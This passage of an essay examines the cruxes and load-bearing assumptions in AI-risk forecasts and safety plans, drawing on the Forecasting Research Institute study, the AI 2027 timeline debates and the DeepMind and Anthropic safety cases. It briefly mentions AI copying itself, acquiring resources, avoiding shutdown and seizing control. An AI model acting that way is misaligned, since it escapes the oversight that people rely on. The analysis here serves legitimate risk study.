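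A question can be informative to one person without bringing two people closer together, so Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much the answer to each question would be expected to narrow the gap between a skeptic and a concerned participant. One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%.

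Here are the median forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 for some of the questions:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Skeptics, if it happens | Skeptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about AI risk | 6% | 32% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 28% | 17% | 1.00% | 0.02% |
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 23% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
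| Major powers go to war | 40% | 19% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

The top row shows the kind of asymmetry Lewis described, with a large effect on one side and none on the other. Each group also cared a great deal about whether the people it trusts would change their minds. We can learn from such a crux whose judgment someone relies on, but not which premise their view depends on, since the trusted people might change their minds for many different reasons.

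### What the 5% does and doesn't tell us

The Forecasting Research Institute points out that no single question was likely to close much of the gap, because if one could, the two sides would already disagree less. A skeptic at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, since a higher chance would by itself put their present forecast above 0.1%. Suppose a skeptic would jump to 50% on seeing an AI seize control of a small country, but gives this a one in a thousand chance. Whether this happens is plainly a crux, but the skeptic should expect the answer to barely change the gap. The 5% therefore doesn't prove that neither side's view has a crux.

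The researchers also looked almost entirely for cruxes that would have an answer by 2030, and they never asked how participants would respond to several surprising events together. One exception to the 2030 limit, whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070, was the most informative question for the median concerned participant. It was about 9% as informative as the oracle, compared with about 2% for the best question with a 2030 deadline.

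Longer-term forecasts suggest that much of the disagreement may be about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. The groups gave similar chances (40% and 30%) to a broader set of very bad outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being, over the next thousand years. If timing was the crux, nobody could have tested it by 2030.

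The answers about growth are evidence against this. If growth did exceed 15% before 2070, the world would be changing about as fast as the concerned group expects. Even then, the median skeptic's forecast was only 0.5%, compared with 26% for the median concerned participant. The skeptics were also doubtful because they thought that many things would have to go wrong before humanity died out, that killing everyone is very hard, and that people would probably find ways to control AI.

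Suppose a skeptic thinks a catastrophe requires five independent steps and gives each a 25% chance, for a total of about 0.1%. If they learn that one step is certain, the total rises only to about 0.4%, because the other four still have to happen. Each of the skeptic's doubts separately supports the conclusion that humanity will survive, so losing one changes little. But someone who believes in the catastrophe because they expect all five steps would change their mind if any one were disproved.

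Several of the concerned participants would reject this picture. They thought survival required many things to go right, which would make theirs the belief with many independent supports. If both groups are right about the structure of their own reasons, each could lose many arguments without changing its view much.

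## Load-bearing assumptions in AI-risk arguments and research agendas

The forecast behind *AI 2027* has five consecutive steps and could fail at any of them. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 with a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. The story's timeline was faster than the group's middle estimate. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 20% chance that AI would develop at least that fast.

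Later that month Steve Newman, a software engineer who expected much slower progress, went looking for the forecast's "key load-bearing arguments" in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. The forecasters had estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra computing power. They had also estimated a speed-up factor for each milestone, meaning how many times faster AI research would go with the help of the AI available by then. Newman summarized their middle estimates:

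| Milestone | What AI can do | Time from previous milestone, without AI help | Speed-up factor once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench solved | Match the best human coders on a set of AI research tasks | Reached in 2026 | 1.05 to 1.6 |
| Superhuman coder | Do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply | 2.5 to 6 years | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and more cheaply | 3.4 years | 25 |
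| Superintelligent AI researcher | Do AI research vastly better than the best human | 19 years | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Do every cognitive task much better than the best human | 95 years | 2,000 |

The last three stages add up to about 117 years. Dividing each stage's length by the speed-up factor at its start gives 8 months, 9 months and a little under 5 months, or about 22 months in all. The forecast time is even shorter because the factor keeps rising during each stage.

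So the short timeline depends on very large speed-ups, and Newman argued that they would also have to be very broad. AI could already write a simple video game far faster than a person, but a 2,000-fold gain would require it to speed up almost every part of building a better model, including collecting data and judging the results.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a rule from computing about jobs that can only partly be sped up. If a fraction *f* of the work goes no faster and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

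1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

Suppose a job takes 100 days and AI can do 99 days' worth of it instantly. The job still takes a day, so it gets done 100 times faster, and making AI better at the other 99 days' work can't speed it up further. Newman imagined AI research as 200 activities, with AI far better than people at 150, moderately better at 40, and little or no better at 10. If those 10 make up 1% of the work, progress can speed up at most 100-fold.

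That rules out a 2,000-fold speedup, but if only 1% of the work never speeds up and the rest speeds up as forecast, the last three stages still take only about 3 years instead of 22 months. If 10% never speeds up, they take more than 13 years. Newman's objection is therefore serious only if a fairly large part of AI research resists automation.

The forecasters had anticipated the objection. They imagined an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but no help at running them, which takes up half of researchers' time. Progress could still more than double, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. Newman replied that AI research has many more than two parts, and that better choices in one part won't make up for every bottleneck elsewhere. He also expected good judgment about experiments to be one of the later skills AI would acquire.

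### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher can do the best human researcher's whole job, including the part that is hardest for AI. If AI is still bad enough at 10 of the 200 activities to hold up the rest, nobody has built a superhuman AI researcher yet.

Greenblatt added that AI could speed up an activity without being better at it than people. The forecast has these AIs working 30 times as fast as humans, so even if they only match people at the last 10 activities, Newman's limit rises from 100-fold to 3,000-fold. Computing power could still hold them back, because thinking faster doesn't produce more chips to run experiments on. Greenblatt guessed that the best employee at an AI company gets about ten times as much out of the same chips as the median one, and that a sufficiently superhuman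 AI might get 100 times as much as the best. But he thought the forecast's speed-up factors were too high and its estimates of the time needed without AI help were somewhat too long.

Newman accepted the correction and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he still doubted that AI would soon be good at everything, and this was now a reason to expect the milestones themselves to take longer. In the table, his doubt now applies to the second-to-last column instead of the last.

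This left Newman with new cruxes. One was how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. Another was whether such large speed-ups were possible with a roughly fixed supply of chips, data and human experts. To judge that, he wanted a full list of what goes into building a new model, but couldn't find one.

### Newman's signposts in late 2026

Newman had also suggested what to watch for. If AI gave at least a modest boost to a steadily growing range of AI research tasks, the obstacles he described probably weren't slowing progress much. If it helped a lot with some tasks but the range stayed narrow, or people had to supervise it as closely as before, the forecast was too optimistic. He suggested watching, too, whether AI became as useful in other kinds of work.

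Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on AI 2027's measurable predictions was at about 65% of the forecast pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

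In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's estimate into a speed-up factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

A 1.7-fold speedup doesn't show that AI helps with nearly everything, because by Amdahl's law AI could produce it by doing 41% of the work instantly without helping with the rest. A 25-fold speedup would require AI to speed up at least 96% of the work, and a 250-fold speedup at least 99.6%.

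Tests of whole jobs still show large gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models some of its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models averaged 65% of the available marks in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

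In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) ran a test closer to Newman's question by giving AI agents a whole research project. They asked the agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments.

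The speed-up is ahead of schedule, and the range of tasks seems to be growing. But AI is still weak at original research, which it has to master before the factor can reach 25. This is roughly the order Newman expected. He never said how broad the gains had to be by any given date, so both he and the forecasters could reasonably see the evidence as supporting them.

The new forecast also has a load-bearing premise, METR's estimate of the rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single reason they changed their minds, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. But the forecast doesn't depend entirely on that report. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated also gives late 2027, and extrapolating from what staff report about their productivity gives mid-2028.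 If METR's estimate turned out to be much too high, the date would probably move by somewhere between a few months and two years.

### How titotal tested the forecast's growth curve

Newman had looked for the doubtful premise by reading the argument. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, instead analyzed the equations and code of AI 2027's timeline model. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* covers only the forecast's route to a superhuman coder.

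One of the forecast's two methods for that stage used METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon". A time horizon of one hour means that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The forecasters gave about a 40% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially, with every doubling taking equally long. They gave roughly another 40% to faster growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all later doublings is limited:

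4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035. An AI that can manage only 15 nanoseconds of human work can't do anything, so the result depended far more on the assumed curve than on what AI could do in 2025.

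titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, and they matched about equally well, so you couldn't tell from the data which was right. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

Lifland conceded several errors, dropped one of the arguments for faster-than-exponential growth and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He still found such growth plausible, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier for an AI than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. His updated models gave a superhuman coder roughly a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He said that someone certain that growth wouldn't be faster than exponential should give a significantly lower figure, though still above 10%.

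Around the same time, Lifland pushed back his median date for a superhuman coder by about two years, to 2030 in the model he preferred. He had made that change before the critique came out, so it isn't evidence of the critique's effect. He first said the critique wouldn't move the group's median much, then added that corrections it prompted plausibly would.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, later moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed the dispute over the curve's shape among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates became slightly earlier.

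So the faster curve was load-bearing in the 2025 model, but it probably wasn't a crux for the people who built the model. They largely stopped relying on the curve and still expected AI to automate coding soon, much as the mayor could lose the river gauge and still expect a flood. A commenter who defended the group had described the model as a check on a worldview the forecasters already held. If so, even a perfect refutation of the model would have changed their minds only a little.

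### Working backward from a good outcome

Another way to look for a weak premise is to suppose that the conclusion is false and ask what went wrong. *Nontrivial pillars of IABIED*, a LessWrong post, does this for the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The post's author agrees with the book, but imagines that AI goes well without any major change of course and looks for the belief most likely to have failed. The three candidates are that general intelligence beats specialized systems even at their own specialties, that a smart enough adversary will always find a way around a barrier, and that engineers with big computers can soon outdo natural selection at almost everything. A commenter gave a different list of seven steps and thought the weakest were those about what an AI would want, such as whether it would have goals at all and whether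 people could correct bad ones gradually. The three pillars are almost entirely about what AI could do, so checking only those would miss the steps the commenter doubted most. The method can only find weak premises that someone has already included in the argument.

### What safety plans assume

Research agendas depend on premises too. In 2022 Soares reviewed a series of alignment plans and argued that most failed to address the possibility that an AI's abilities could suddenly extend to new areas while its good behavior did not. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, lists several assumptions about AI progress and explains how each one shapes the lab's safety plan.

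DeepMind assumes that AI won't stop improving at human level, that very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and that AI might accelerate its own development. If AI stopped at human level, people could check its work themselves, and DeepMind would have less need to develop AI that helps them do so. If powerful AI were certain to be decades away, researchers could spend more time on slow theoretical work that might give stronger guarantees. These assumptions are "important" by RAND's 1993 test, because DeepMind would change its plan if they were false. But the plan's success doesn't rest on them, since the job would mostly be easier if they were wrong.

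The plan also assumes that developers will keep building AI broadly as they do now. If a very different kind of AI replaced today's, many safety methods designed for current training would no longer apply, and researchers might have to start again with little time left.

DeepMind's plan probably depends most on the assumption that AI progress will be roughly continuous. DeepMind expects no large, sudden jump in AI's general abilities as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that is right, researchers can test their methods on each new model and fix problems before they become dangerous. If abilities did jump, a method that had passed every test might fail for the first time on an AI that nobody could correct. The plan would need methods that work on the first try, which is close to what Soares thought was missing in 2022.

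The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't refute this assumption, because DeepMind measures continuity against computing power and research effort, and AI that does research adds to that effort. But people still have to run the tests and understand the results, and they would have less time to do both.

Anthropic argued in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. That argument has a similar weak point. Such a conclusion could rest on the models being unable to cause a catastrophe, on their not being inclined to, or on safeguards that would stop them. If all three were solid and independent, the conclusion would still hold if any one of them failed.

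METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's agreement therefore depended mostly on the premise that capabilities were limited.

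That premise is also vulnerable, because Anthropic and its competitors are working as fast as they can to make their models more capable. About two weeks after the review, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If the models' capabilities stop being limited, Anthropic will have to base the same conclusion on alignment and safeguards, the parts of the case that METR found less convincing.
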